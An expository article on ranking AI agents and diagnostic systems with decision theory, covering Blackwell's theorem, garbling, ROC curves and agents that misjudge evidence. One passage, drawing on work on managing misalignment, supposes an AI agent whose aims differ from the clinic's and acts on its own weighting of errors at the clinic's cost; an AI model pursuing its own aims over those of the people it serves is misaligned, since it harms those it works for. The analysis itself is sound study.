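# Comparing AI agents across all decision problems and within task families

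## What it means for one agent to be better than another

In decision theory, an agent is anything that takes in information and chooses an action, such as a physician, a weather forecaster, a trading program, or an AI system that screens X-rays. To compare two agents, we ask whose choices lead to better results. Sometimes one agent does at least as well as the other on every task, so the ranking needs no qualification. More often, each does better on some tasks, and a ranking means little unless we specify which tasks it covers and how much each one matters.

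The theory comes from statistics. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, took up an idea of Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman and ranked one source of data above another when a statistician could do at least as well with it in any decision. Economists then applied the idea to information as something people pay for. Marschak (1969), in *Economics of Information Systems*, also compared people with machines. Drawing on psycholinguists, he judged people to be poor at transmitting and storing information compared with telephones and record tapes, but thought their ability to recognize patterns was superb in many cases. These differences don't establish that either is better overall, and the same difficulty arises in comparing present-day AI systems.

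### States, signals and payoffs

A decision problem consists of states, actions and payoffs. The state is the fact about the world that matters to the choice and that the agent does not know when it acts. The agent chooses from a set of actions, and each action has a payoff in each state. Marschak's example has two states (cancer, no cancer) and three actions (surgery, radiotherapy, no treatment), so someone has to specify six payoffs before anyone can judge a choice. Statisticians often minimize losses instead of maximizing payoffs, which is equivalent.

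Before any evidence comes in, the agent gives each state a probability, its prior. Then it sees a signal, such as a test result or a model's score. An experiment, in the statistician's sense, is a source of such signals, described by the probability of each signal in each state. (Economists also call it an information structure.) Bayes' rule combines the prior with these probabilities into a posterior, the probability of each state after the signal:

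$$p(s \mid x) = \frac{p(s)\,P(x \mid s)}{\sum_{s'} p(s')\,P(x \mid s')}$$

where $s$ is a state and $x$ a signal.

What remains is the policy, the rule by which the agent actually turns signals into actions. Blackwell's term is "decision procedure", and nothing in the definition requires the rule to be a sensible one. If $d(x)$ is the action that the policy assigns to signal $x$, and $u$ the payoff, then the expected payoff is

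$$\sum_{s} p(s) \sum_{x} P(x \mid s)\, u(d(x), s).$$

The inner sum is the average payoff in one state over the signals the agent might receive there. The outer sum weights the states by the prior. An agent that picks the best action for every posterior gets the highest expected payoff its experiment allows, which Tamuz (2026), in *The Value and Cost of Information*, calls the value of the experiment in that problem. An actual agent may get less than this value because it may not always pick the best action.

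Tamuz includes the prior in the decision problem, while Blackwell leaves it out and keeps a separate expected loss for each state. Leaving the prior out, and specifying one when a calculation needs it, separates the agent's beliefs from what is at stake.

### Three diagnostic systems

Suppose half of a clinic's patients have a disease, so the prior is 1/2. The clinic can treat a patient or send the patient home. It can choose among three AI systems that read a scan and either raise an alarm or do not. System A raises an alarm for 90% of sick patients and 40% of healthy ones, system B for 60% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones, and system C for 70% of sick patients and 40% of healthy ones. A and B are each right in 75% of cases, and C is right in 65%.

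Now let a miss (a sick patient sent home) cost 5 and a false alarm (a healthy patient treated) cost 1. Treatment is then worthwhile whenever the probability of disease exceeds 1/6. After an alarm from A that probability is 9/13, and without one it is 1/7, just under the threshold. The clinic therefore does best to follow A, and its expected loss per patient is

$$\tfrac12 \times 0.1 \times 5 + \tfrac12 \times 0.4 \times 1 = 0.45.$$

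With B, a patient who triggers no alarm still has the disease with probability 4/13, or about 31%. This is well above the treatment threshold of 1/6, so the clinic does best to treat that patient too, which means treating everyone. It misses no sick patients but treats every healthy one needlessly, for an expected loss of 0.50, the same as it would have by treating everyone without any system.

Swapping the penalties for the two errors reverses the ranking. Treatment is now worthwhile only when the probability is above 5/6, or about 83%. An alarm from A leaves the probability at about 69%, so A's user treats no one and loses 0.50. An alarm from B raises it to 6/7, or about 86%, so B's user treats after an alarm and loses 0.45.

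| Cost of a miss | Cost of a false alarm | Loss with A | Loss with B | Loss with C | Loss with no system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If the clinic makes the best use of whichever system it has, System C never beats A or B, whatever the costs. C is no better than A because it raises just as many false alarms and catches fewer sick patients. Blackwell's theorem explains the more surprising result that C never beats B, even though it catches more sick patients than B does.

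These averages don't show how the loss is divided between sick and healthy patients. Börgers (2023), in *Notes on Blackwell Dominance*, follows Blackwell in listing the expected loss in each state in a "risk vector". If missing a sick patient has a loss of 5, the clinic that follows A has a risk of 0.5 for a sick patient and 0.4 for a healthy one. The clinic that owns B and treats everyone has risks of 0 and 1. Sick patients should prefer the clinic with B, although A has the lower average. *Measuring Choice Difficulty* (2026) defines a ranking that requires one side to do at least as well in every state. Neither clinic does so even within this single problem, so which one is better depends on the prior probability that a patient is sick.

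### Four ways in which agents differ

The three systems differ only in what they allow the clinic to observe, but whole agents differ in other ways too. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, separate an AI agent's accuracy, its values and its reach, meaning the acts and problems open to it. Accuracy is worth splitting further into what the agent observes and how well it uses what it observes, because a careless reader with a sharp scan and an expert with a blurred one can have the same error rate but need quite different remedies.

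C never does better than B when staff respond to the alarms optimally, but it can when they follow a rigid rule. Suppose a hospital requires staff to treat whenever the alarm sounds and never otherwise. If a miss has a loss of 5, the expected loss rises from 0.50 to 1.05 under B, but only to 0.95 under C.

*Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) lists four errors that can cause this loss of payoff. The decision maker may start from the wrong prior, fail to extract the information from the signal, update on it incorrectly, or hold the right posterior and still choose the wrong action. A doctor makes the last of these errors if she correctly puts the chance of disease at 31% after B's silence but sends the patient home because 31% is less than half. An unlucky outcome is not an error, so someone who carries an umbrella because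 of a sound forecast of rain has not decided badly if the day stays dry.

We can measure such losses only if the person could have identified the best action. Hullman and colleagues examined 39 studies that claimed to find flaws in people's decisions with AI assistance. Only 10 gave at least one group of participants enough information to identify the right choice. In the other 29, participants who seemed to use evidence poorly may have been making reasonable guesses about an unstated problem.

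A change in reach can reverse a ranking even when everyone's evidence and losses stay the same. In the earlier case, a miss carried a loss of 5 and a false alarm a loss of 1. If we add a third action, a biopsy that carries a loss of 0.2 and settles the diagnosis, A's user does best to order one for every patient, for an average loss of 0.20. B's user does best to treat on an alarm, which is right six times in seven, and order a biopsy for everyone else, for an average loss of 0.18. So A is the better system for a clinic without biopsies, but B is better if biopsies are available. An agent with B and access to biopsies also does far better than an agent with A and no such access (0.18 against 0.45), but that difference is not entirely due to the AI system.

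Finally, agents can differ in their aims. Suppose an agent sees A's alarms and reasons perfectly, but counts false alarms as five times worse than misses, while the clinic counts misses as five times worse than false alarms. The agent treats no one and, by the clinic's payoffs, loses 2.5 per patient. A comparison of agents with different aims therefore has to specify whose payoffs count. Different aims are then one more source of loss, which other strengths may or may not offset. Herrmann and colleagues give the example of a financial adviser who is competent enough to be worth hiring despite fees the client would rather not pay.

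### Three senses of "better"

Calling one agent better than another may mean that it does at least as well in every decision problem, in every problem of a stated family, or on a weighted average of problems. These claims differ greatly in strength, but people easily switch between them.

The most useful claim is that one agent is better than another on every decision problem, because it holds for all users, whatever their priors and payoffs. Marschak gave it a special place among rankings of information for this reason. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) recommends it for evaluators of human and AI decisions who are unsure which payoffs apply. When we compare only experiments, each with its best policy, the relation is called Blackwell dominance. Nobody can check it by trying every decision problem, since there are infinitely many,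 but Blackwell's theorem offers another test.

The claim that one agent is better than another in every decision problem often fails. It fails for A and B, since each wins at one set of costs. It fails more often as the number of states grows. One source of information may separate two states that another source confuses, and be worse everywhere else. *Measuring Choice Difficulty* points out that some decision problem could depend only on that distinction. The result is a partial order, a ranking that may leave some pairs unranked. The pairs it does rank are ranked consistently, because if X never does worse than Y, and Y never does worse than Z, then X never does worse than Z.

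Blackwell gives an example of such an order. A statistician knows how common two traits are in a population and wants to find out whether they occur independently or together at some other specified rate. The statistician can draw each observation from people with the first trait, people without it, people with the second trait, or people without the second. Sampling the rarest of these four groups is the most informative choice in every decision problem, and sampling its complement is the least informative. The two groups in between cannot be ranked against each other, except in special cases where their frequencies coincide with others.

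Some pairs of agents that can't be ranked across all decision problems can be ranked within a family of problems. In the clinic, with the prior still at 1/2, A is never worse than B across all treat-or-send-home problems in which a miss is at least as bad as a false alarm. A misses 30 percentage points fewer of the sick and raises alarms for 30 points more of the healthy. Since the two groups are equal in size, this is an improvement whenever a miss is the worse error. If B's user does better by treating everyone, A's user can do the same. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, introduced an early version of this approach by restricting the comparison to problems with a fixed number of actions. Weber (2009), in *Simple methods for evaluating and comparing binary experiments*, ranks two-outcome tests over a class of "balanced" problems and obtains a finer ordering than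 Blackwell's.

A ranking over a family is usually still partial, because two agents are unranked if each does better than the other on at least one problem. Adding problems to a family can make a ranked pair unranked, but the only new rankings it can create are between agents that were tied. Removing problems has the opposite effect. A family with one problem and one prior ranks every pair, because each agent has a single expected payoff.

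A weighted average also gives each agent a single number, so the resulting order is complete: any two agents are either ranked or tied. But the order depends on the weights. If the problem where a miss has a loss of 5 gets weight $w$ and the problem where a false alarm has a loss of 5 gets weight $1-w$, A's average loss is $0.50 - 0.05w$ and B's is $0.45 + 0.05w$. A is therefore better when $w$ is above one half, and B is better when it is below. More data about the two agents couldn't settle which is better, because the answer depends on how much each problem matters. C's average loss is 0.50 whatever the weight, so C never beats either.

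Familiar summary scores often conceal weights of this kind. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) describes two diagnostic systems that are both perfectly calibrated, meaning that events given probability $p$ happen in a fraction $p$ of cases. One gives probabilities of 0, 1/2 and 1, in a sixth, two thirds and a sixth of cases. The other gives about 0.21 half the time and about 0.79 the other half. They tie on resolution, a standard measure of how far forecasts spread around the base rate. Suppose the benefit of treatment is the amount by which the probability exceeds a threshold. The system with three forecasts is then worth more at a threshold of 1/4 (0.292 against 0.269), and the one with two forecasts is worth more at 1/2 (0.144 against 0.083). The systems tie on resolution because their values are the same when averaged with equal weight on every threshold from 0 to 1,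 but a clinic has only one threshold, or a few, and no reason to care about the rest.

Averaging also assumes that payoffs from different problems share a scale. Multiplying every payoff in one problem by ten leaves the best action after each signal unchanged, but makes that problem count ten times as much in the total. Marschak proved a related result about decisions with several criteria, such as speed and cost: a gain in the expected value of every criterion guarantees a gain in expected utility only if utility is a weighted sum of the criteria. The weight given to each problem may also differ between agents. Herrmann and colleagues note that an AI system with more options than its user will meet problems the user would never have faced. Their averages can therefore cover different sets of problems, and a capable agent that attracts hard problems may have the lower average even if it would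 do better than the user on every problem they share.

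## Garbling and Blackwell's theorem

A clinic with system A from the earlier example can use it to build system C. The clinic runs A on a scan, then randomly reports "positive" with probability 0.76 if A raises an alarm and 0.16 if it doesn't. Sick patients then get a positive report with probability $0.9 \times 0.76 + 0.1 \times 0.16 = 0.70$, and healthy patients with probability $0.4 \times 0.76 + 0.6 \times 0.16 = 0.40$, which are C's rates. So a clinic with A can always do at least as well as a clinic with C.

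Adding noise to a signal obviously can't make it more useful. Blackwell's theorem is the converse, which is much less obvious. If one experiment is worth at least as much as another in every decision problem, then the second can be reproduced by adding noise to the first. To test whether one experiment is at least as good as another in all of these infinitely many problems, we only need to check whether there is a single table of probabilities that converts the first into the second.

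### Garbling as matrix multiplication

An experiment with finitely many states and signals is a matrix with a row for each state and a column for each signal. Each row sums to one. The recipe is a matrix too, with a row for each original signal and a column for each new report. Its entries are probabilities and its rows also sum to one, which makes it "row-stochastic". If $P$ and $Q$ are experiments on the same states, $Q$ is a garbling of $P$ when $Q = PK$ for some row-stochastic matrix $K$. With sick patients in the first row and alarms in the first column, C is a garbling of A because

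$$\begin{pmatrix}0.7 & 0.3\\ 0.4 & 0.6\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.9 & 0.1\\ 0.4 & 0.6\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.76 & 0.24\\ 0.16 & 0.84\end{pmatrix}.$$

The noise may depend on A's signal but not on the patient's true condition, which the person adding the noise doesn't know.

C is also a garbling of B. If B's owner randomly keeps 94% of the positive reports and turns 34% of the negative reports into positive ones, the rate of positive reports matches C's: $0.6 \times 0.94 + 0.4 \times 0.34 = 0.70$ for the sick and $0.1 \times 0.94 + 0.9 \times 0.34 = 0.40$ for the healthy. C therefore never beats B, even though it catches more of the sick. B's owner can catch just as many by adding positive reports at random, without producing more false alarms than C.

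The same calculation gives no valid garbling between A and B. To turn A into B, the owner would have to report "positive" with probability 0.70 after an alarm and −0.30 after silence. To turn B into A, the probability after an alarm would have to be 1.30. These are the only solutions of the equations, and probabilities must lie between 0 and 1, so neither system is a garbling of the other.

### Four equivalent conditions

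For finitely many states and signals, the following four conditions on $P$ and $Q$ are equivalent:

1. $Q$ is a garbling of $P$.
2. Whatever the available actions, any pattern of behaviour that is achievable with $Q$ is also achievable with $P$. A pattern of behaviour means the probability of each action in each state.
3. In every decision problem, $P$ is worth at least as much as $Q$.
4. The posteriors under $P$ are a mean-preserving spread of the posteriors under $Q$.

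The second condition is close to Blackwell's own definition, which used the set of achievable risk vectors. It matters to anyone who cares how the loss is divided between sick and healthy patients. A clinic with A can achieve any pair of risks for those two groups that a clinic with C can.

In the fourth condition, a "mean-preserving spread" means we can get the posteriors under $P$ by splitting each posterior under $Q$ into several whose weighted average is the original. At a prior of 1/2, a positive report from C puts the probability of disease at 7/11 (about 64%). Suppose C's reports come from A by the recipe above, and someone who has seen a positive report now learns what A showed. About 90% of the time A showed an alarm, and the probability rises to 9/13 (69%). The rest of the time A was silent, and the probability falls to 1/7 (14%). The average of these two probabilities, weighted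 by how often each occurs, is still 7/11.

None of this depends on the prior, as long as every state has some chance of occurring. *The Blackwell relation defines no lattice* (Bertschinger and Rauh, 2014) explains why. Changing the prior from $p$ to $q$ gives every choice the same expected payoff as keeping $p$ and multiplying the payoffs in each state $s$ by $q(s)/p(s)$. Since the third condition covers all payoffs, an experiment that dominates at one such prior dominates at all of them. For example, A is at least as good as C both for a hospital where the disease is rare and for one where it is common.

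QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments*, a lecture with worked code, adds a version in terms of uncertainty, which can be measured by any concave function of the posterior, such as entropy. A dominating experiment lowers expected uncertainty at least as much on every such measure. Conversely, an experiment that does so on every measure dominates, but doing so on only one is not enough. A and B tie on entropy, each lowering it by about 0.21 bits in expectation, against 0.07 for C, but a clinic with lopsided costs clearly prefers one of them to the other.

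### Proof

The easy direction is the imitation argument from the opening example. Suppose $Q = PK$, and let $D$ be any policy for someone who observes $Q$, written as a matrix that gives the probability of each action after each signal. Then $QD$ contains the probability of each action in each state, and

$$QD = (PK)D = P(KD).$$

Someone who observes $P$ can use the matrix $KD$ as a policy, garbling the signal with $K$ and then following $D$. This policy produces the same action probabilities in every state, so the second condition holds. The expected payoff depends on the policy only through these probabilities, so the third condition follows.

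Posteriors give another proof of the same conclusion. The posterior after a garbled signal is an average of the posteriors after the original signals that might have produced it, so the first condition implies the fourth. For any fixed action, the expected payoff is linear in the posterior. The best expected payoff is the maximum of these linear functions, so it is convex in the posterior. Spreading out the posteriors around the same mean cannot lower the average of a convex function, so the fourth condition implies the third.

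The hard direction is from the third condition back to the first. Demuynck (2026), in *Informativeness and Blackwell's theorem*, proves it with a separating hyperplane, and *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) credits a particularly simple proof of this kind to de Oliveira. Suppose $Q$ is not a garbling of $P$. The set of all garblings $PK$ is convex, because a mixture of two recipes is another recipe. It is also closed and bounded. A point outside such a set can always be separated from it, so there is a matrix $U$ with

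$$\sum_{i,j} U_{ij}\,Q_{ij} \;>\; \sum_{i,j} U_{ij}\,(PK)_{ij} \quad\text{for every row-stochastic } K.$$

We can use $U$ as the payoff table of a decision problem with one action for each signal of $Q$, where action $j$ pays $U_{ij}$ in state $i$ and all states are equally likely. Someone who observes $Q$ can take action $j$ after signal $j$, for an expected payoff equal to the left-hand side divided by the number of states. For someone who observes $P$, every policy is a row-stochastic matrix with one column per action, so it is one of the $K$s on the right-hand side, and even the best of these earns strictly less. So if $Q$ is not a garbling of $P$, there is a problem in which $Q$ is worth more and the third condition fails, which completes the proof.

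The clinic example has such a matrix, with payoffs of −1 for a miss, −5 for a false alarm and 0 otherwise. Let $P$ be A and $Q$ be B. Following B gives a sum of $-0.4 \times 1 - 0.1 \times 5 = -0.9$. If A's user treats with probability $a$ after an alarm and $b$ after silence, the sum is $-1 - 1.1a - 2.9b$, which is at most −1. Dividing −0.9 and −1 by two gives the losses of 0.45 and 0.50 in the earlier table.

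Börgers proves the same result using a zero-sum game. The theorem is strong because the third condition only gives $P$'s owner a good reply to each decision problem, possibly a different one each time, while the first requires a single garbling that works for all of them. In the game, one player assigns a loss between 0 and 1 to each combination of a state and a signal of $Q$. The other player chooses a garbling of $P$ to keep the expected loss no higher than under $Q$. If the second player can do this for each choice of losses, then in equilibrium one garbling does it for all of them. That garbling can't make any signal more likely than $Q$ does in any state, because the first player could then assign a loss of 1 to that signal in that state and 0 to everything else. Since the probabilities in each state sum to one under both experiments, the garbling must equal $Q$.

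### From Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman to Blackwell

In his 1951 paper, Blackwell cited Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman's definition as a private communication. The idea of garbling appears in that paper as "sufficiency", by analogy with a sufficient statistic, which keeps all the information in the data about the unknown state. Blackwell proved that if one experiment is sufficient for another, it is always at least as informative. He proved the converse only for two states, and wrote that whether the two relations are equivalent in general "is not known".

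Sherman and Stein settled the question for experiments with finitely many outcomes. In 1953 Blackwell gave a new proof and removed that restriction, so some authors call the result the Blackwell–Sherman–Stein theorem. Sherman pointed out that several of Blackwell's results for two states and finitely many outcomes were already in Hardy, Littlewood and Pólya's book *Inequalities* (1934), "somewhat disguised".

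An experiment is mathematically the same as a noisy communication channel, with the state as the input and the signal as the output. According to *Unique Information Through the Lens of Channel Ordering*, Shannon independently proposed an ordering of channels based on how well codes perform over them, and this ordering is weaker than Blackwell's. Ranking channels by capacity alone is often too coarse to be useful in practice.

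### Two states and the ROC curve

With two states, we can draw the comparison as an ROC curve, which plots the detection rate (the share of sick patients who get treated) against the false-alarm rate (the share of healthy ones who do). If a system either raises an alarm or doesn't, treating only the patients it flags gives one point, which is (0.4, 0.9) for A. Treating nobody gives (0, 0) and treating everybody gives (1, 1), and neither policy needs a system. By choosing at random between these policies, the user can reach any point on the straight lines that join their points.

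Goela and Raginsky (2018), in *Channel Polarization through the Lens of Blackwell Measures*, state the criterion as a consequence of Blackwell's theorem. With two states, one experiment dominates another exactly when its region of achievable points contains the other's. Reversing every decision on the upper edge of a region gives its lower edge, so we only need to compare the upper edges, which are the ROC curves.

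A's and B's curves cross, so neither system dominates the other. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, B detects 60% of the sick, while A's user can detect only 22.5%. At a rate of 40%, A detects 90%, while B's user can detect only about 73%. C detects 70% at a false-alarm rate of 40%, which puts it well below A's curve and just below B's.

When two curves cross, which one a user prefers depends on the losses from the two errors. Points with the same expected loss lie on a straight line, which gets steeper as false alarms become worse relative to misses. The user picks the point where the curve touches the line with the lowest expected loss. With a prior of 1/2 and misses five times as bad as false alarms, the slope is 1/5 and A's point is best. If false alarms are instead five times as bad as misses, the slope is 5 and B's point is best. If one curve is nowhere below another, its user does at least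 as well at every slope.

So far this covers only problems with two actions, in which the agent acts when the posterior passes a cut-off. *Notes on Blackwell Dominance with Only Two States of the World* (Börgers, 2023) proves that checking these problems is enough when there are two states. The posterior is then a single number $p$, and the best expected payoff is a piecewise linear function of $p$, with one piece for each action worth using. Any such function is a straight line plus a sum of value functions of two-action problems, one for each bend.

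The clinic with a biopsy shows how this works. A miss has a loss of 5, a false alarm 1 and a biopsy 0.2. The lowest expected loss at posterior $p$ is

$$\min(5p,\; 0.2,\; 1-p) = 5p - 5\max(p-0.04,\,0) - \max(p-0.8,\,0).$$

The first term on the right averages 2.5 for every system, since posteriors average to the prior. The other two terms are the gains from two-action problems with cut-offs at 4% and 80%. Every patient's posterior stays above 4% under both systems, so they tie on the 4% problem. Only B ever raises a patient's posterior above 80%, which gives it an advantage of 0.02, the whole difference between the losses of 0.20 and 0.18 found earlier. B does better with the biopsy available because the biopsy replaces a cut-off at 1/6 with one at 80%, where A doesn't help.

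An experiment that is at least as good as another at every cut-off is therefore at least as good in any sum of cut-off problems, and so in every two-state problem. Börgers also shows that we only have to check the cut-offs equal to the posteriors of the experiment that is supposed to dominate. To check that A dominates C, we only need to look at 1/7 and 9/13, where A and C tie. Between those cut-offs, A is ahead. A fails the same check against B, because when treatment is worth $p - 9/13$, A's user gains nothing and B's user gains about 0.058.

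Blackwell gave an even quicker test for two experiments with only two signals each. One dominates the other exactly when the interval between its two posteriors contains the interval between the other's. C's posteriors, 33% and 64%, lie inside both A's interval (14% to 69%) and B's (31% to 86%), so A and B both dominate C. A's and B's intervals overlap, but neither contains the other, so neither A nor B dominates the other.

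### Why cut-off problems are not enough with three states

With three states, an experiment can be at least as good as another in every two-action problem and still be worse in a problem with three actions. Bertschinger and Rauh show this with a pair of matrices, which we can read as two allergy tests. A patient is allergic to exactly one of three drugs. The first test identifies the dangerous drug half the time and otherwise gives a blank result. The second test always identifies one of the two safe drugs, chosen at random.

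The doctor must prescribe one of the three drugs. A safe drug is worth 1 and the dangerous one −5, and each drug is equally likely to be the dangerous one. With the second test the doctor always prescribes a drug known to be safe and earns 1. With the first test the doctor also earns 1 when the result isn't blank. After a blank, each drug is worth $(1+1-5)/3 = -1$ on average, so the first test is worth 0 overall. (Bertschinger and Rauh print −2, but their payoffs give 0, and the ranking is the same either way.)

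If the pharmacy no longer has one of the drugs, the doctor still earns 0 with the first test. The second test sometimes identifies the missing drug as the safe one, leaving two drugs that each have an even chance of being dangerous and an average payoff of −2. The second test's value falls to 0, so the two tests tie.

In fact the first test is never worse in any problem with two actions. Let $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$ be the advantage of the first action over the second in each state, multiplied by the prior, and write $x^+$ for $x$ when it is positive and 0 otherwise. Compared with always taking the second action, the first test is worth

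$$\tfrac12\left[d_1^+ + d_2^+ + d_3^+ + (d_1+d_2+d_3)^+\right]$$

and the second is worth

$$\tfrac12\left[(d_1+d_2)^+ + (d_1+d_3)^+ + (d_2+d_3)^+\right].$$

The first expression is never smaller, by a known inequality about three numbers (Hlawka's).

Even so, the second test is not a garbling of the first. Any recipe would have to turn a blank into some report, for example "drug 2 is safe". But a patient allergic to drug 2 gets a blank half of the time, so the recipe would sometimes give this patient that report, which the second test never does. The two-state argument relies on building every convex function on a line from single bends. It doesn't carry over because some value functions over three states have corners where three actions meet, and no sum of two-action problems reproduces them.

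To check whether $P$ dominates $Q$, we only need to consider problems with no more actions than $Q$ has signals. The proof of the theorem used one action for each signal of $Q$, so if $P$ fails to dominate $Q$, it fails in one of these problems.

### Testing a pair with a linear programme

Dominance between any finite pair of systems can be checked with a linear programme. The unknowns are the entries of $K$, and the conditions are all linear: the entries must be non-negative, each row must sum to one, and $PK$ must equal $Q$. The first system dominates the second if a solution exists. Comparing two systems with 100 possible outputs each over 10 states involves 10,000 unknowns and 1,100 equations, which is a small problem by current standards. *Blackwell Boundaries* (Liu, 2026) writes the conditions in an equivalent form, using the joint probabilities of the two signals in one reference state.

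If the linear programme has no solution, duality theory supplies a matrix $U$ like the one in the proof. This matrix is a payoff table for a problem where $Q$ does better, and an analyst can then ask whether anyone is likely to face a problem like that.

Liu proves that there is only one candidate for $K$ when $P$ has as many signals as states and those signals are linearly independent. We can then solve for $K$ and check it for negative entries, as we did with A and B. Geometrically, the signals of $P$ are the corners of a simplex (an interval for two states, a triangle for three), and $P$ dominates $Q$ exactly when every signal of $Q$ lies in that simplex.

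QuantEcon searches for a garbling by least squares instead of linear programming. It starts with an experiment that has two states and three signals, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in one state and 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 in the other. Splitting the middle signal evenly between the outer two gives a test that is right 75% of the time. The search recovers this garbling with an error of about $5 \times 10^{-9}$. When it looks for a garbling that turns the test back into the original experiment, the smallest error it finds is 0.144, because no garbling can restore the middle signal.

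The test is very strict when there are more states than signals. Blackwell considered an experiment with three states whose signal is positive with probability 0, 1/2 and 1. Among experiments with two signals, it dominates only those whose probability of a positive in the second state is halfway between the probabilities in the other two. It therefore doesn't dominate a nearly worthless experiment with probabilities 0.49, 0.50 and 0.52, because the halfway point is 0.505. If the states are equally likely, the option to take a bet that pays 1 in the first and third states and loses 2 in the second is worth nothing with Blackwell's experiment, but about 0.0033 with the nearly worthless one.

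Few people would choose the weak experiment on those grounds. But error rates estimated from data will almost never satisfy such an equation exactly, so a two-signal AI system assessed over many states will rarely pass the test, even against a much worse system. We learn little from a failed test until we know in which problem the other system does better and by how much.

### Observing two sources together

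A clinic that has both A and B can ignore one of them. Ignoring a source is a garbling. For example, the $K$ that ignores B maps each pair of signals to its first member. Having both sources therefore dominates having either one alone, even if neither dominates the other. This holds however the two sources' errors are related, though the size of the gain depends on that relation.

Suppose first that A and B make their errors independently, given the patient's condition. Two alarms put the probability of disease at 93%, and two silences put it at 7%. If the systems disagree it is exactly 50%. Now suppose instead that B raises an alarm only when A does, as if both were the same risk score with a strict and a lenient cut-off. The expected losses are:

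| Cost of a miss | Cost of a false alarm | A alone | B alone | Both, independent errors | Both, B's alarms a subset of A's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.45 |

At equal costs the second system is worth nothing even when its errors are independent, because it can change the decision only when the two systems disagree, and then treating and sending home are equally good. The worst case for owning both is when B's alarms are a subset of A's, since the pair then does only as well as the better system at each of these costs. In that case the pair's ROC curve is the lowest concave curve on or above both original curves. Bertschinger and Rauh show that with two states this curve always describes the least informative experiment that dominates both. With three or more states, a least informative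 experiment that dominates both may not exist.

Blackwell also proved that combining sources preserves rankings if the sources are independent given the state. A panel that replaces C with A can't get worse if both systems' errors are independent of the other members' errors.

Without independence, this can fail. Suppose two states are equally likely and one source is a coin flip. The other source shows the true state when the coin lands heads and the opposite state when it lands tails. Either source alone gives no information about the state, but together they reveal it. C dominates the second source alone, but someone who already sees the coin would do worse with C than with the second source. An AI system that dominates another when each works alone may therefore be the worse addition to a team.

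The same argument applies to knowing where a signal came from. *Learning from a Mixture of Information Sources* (Immorlica, Lucier and colleagues, 2026) compares people who see a signal and its source with people who see only the signal, for example readers of raw reviews with readers of an AI-generated summary. Deleting the source is a garbling, so knowing the source can't hurt. Suppose each patient's scan goes to A or B at random. If the clinic knows which system read it, the expected loss is 0.475, whether misses are five times as bad as false alarms or the reverse. If the clinic doesn't know, the loss rises to 0.50 in both cases, the same as with no system at all. When the two errors are equally bad, knowing which system read the scan doesn't change the expected loss.

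### What the theorem assumes

The owner of the better experiment can always, by imitation, do as well as anyone with the worse one. Actually doing so requires conditions that often don't hold when whole agents are compared.

The first is that the agent uses its signal optimally, which means knowing its error rates and the prior, and choosing the best action for every posterior. Under the hospital's rigid rule, C did better than B when misses did serious harm, even though C is a garbling of B. An agent that misjudges its evidence can lose its advantage in the same way. The theorem therefore ranks what agents could achieve with their information, and ranking their actual performance also requires evidence about their policies.

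Both agents must also have the same actions. The imitating policy $KD$ uses exactly the actions in $D$, so it can't be carried out if one of them is unavailable. When misses do serious harm, a clinic with C and biopsies does better than one with A and no biopsies.

The payoffs also have to be the same. A clinic for which misses are worse than false alarms does better using C itself than relying on the earlier agent that has A but treats false alarms as worse.

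The states must also include everything that affects the signals and that the agent can observe separately. The detection rates of 90% for A and 70% for C are averages over all patients. If C is better for children, a clinic that knows its patients' ages may do best using C for children and A for adults. A's dominance over C holds only for clinics that can't tell such groups apart.

Finally, there must be no other players who react to what the agent knows. An agent deciding alone can ignore extra information, so having it does no harm. When others are involved, the owner of A can still behave as though it had only C, but it may be unable to convince them that it will, and they may act differently before it makes any choice. For example, an insurer with access to applicants' genetic tests might attract fewer applicants than one without, and earn less as a result, even if it promises not to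 look.

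## Agents that misjudge their own evidence

Suppose a clinic uses system A, and treating a healthy patient does five times as much harm as leaving a sick one untreated, so treatment is worthwhile only if the probability of illness is above 5/6. The staff know that A raises an alarm for 90% of sick patients, and they mistakenly conclude that a patient with an alarm is 90% likely to be sick. The true figure is 69%. They therefore treat after every alarm, for an average loss of 1.05 per patient, compared with 0.50 if they had no system and treated no one. With system C, the staff would make the same mistake and put the probability after an alarm at 70%, so they would treat no one and lose 0.50. A is at least as good as C in every decision problem for users who understand it, but these staff would do better with C or with no system.

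Morris and Shin (1997), in *The rationality and efficacy of decisions under uncertainty*, compared an agent who acts on the prior alone with one who first sees an experiment but doesn't know how its signals actually relate to the states. They showed that the experiment can have negative value, and found the exact condition under which it helps in every decision problem.

### Overreaction and underreaction

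The direction of the mistake matters. Whitmeyer (2023), in *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules*, gives an example with two equally likely states. A risky action pays 20 in the good state and −30 in the bad one, and a safe action always pays 0. The risky action is worthwhile only when the probability of the good state is above 3/5. A signal either rules out the good state or raises its probability to 9/16, which is still below 3/5, so an agent who uses Bayes' rule always plays safe and earns 0. An agent who overreacts to the favourable signal, and believes the probability is 5/8, takes the risky action. That signal arrives eight times in nine, so this agent loses 5/3 on average, whereas an agent who saw no signal would play safe and earn 0.

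An agent underreacts when its belief ends up between the prior and the correct posterior. Whitmeyer credits Morris and Shin, and later Braghieri, with showing that such an agent never does worse with a signal than with none. But a more informative signal can be worse for it than a less informative one. Suppose the agent always moves halfway from the prior to the correct posterior. One experiment leads to correct posteriors of 0 and 3/4, with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3. After the higher one, the agent believes 5/8 and takes the risk, and its average payoff over the whole experiment is 5. A more informative experiment splits the 3/4 into 5/8 and 7/8, each with probability 1/3. When the correct posterior is 5/8, the agent believes only 9/16 and wrongly plays safe, which lowers its average payoff to about 4.58.

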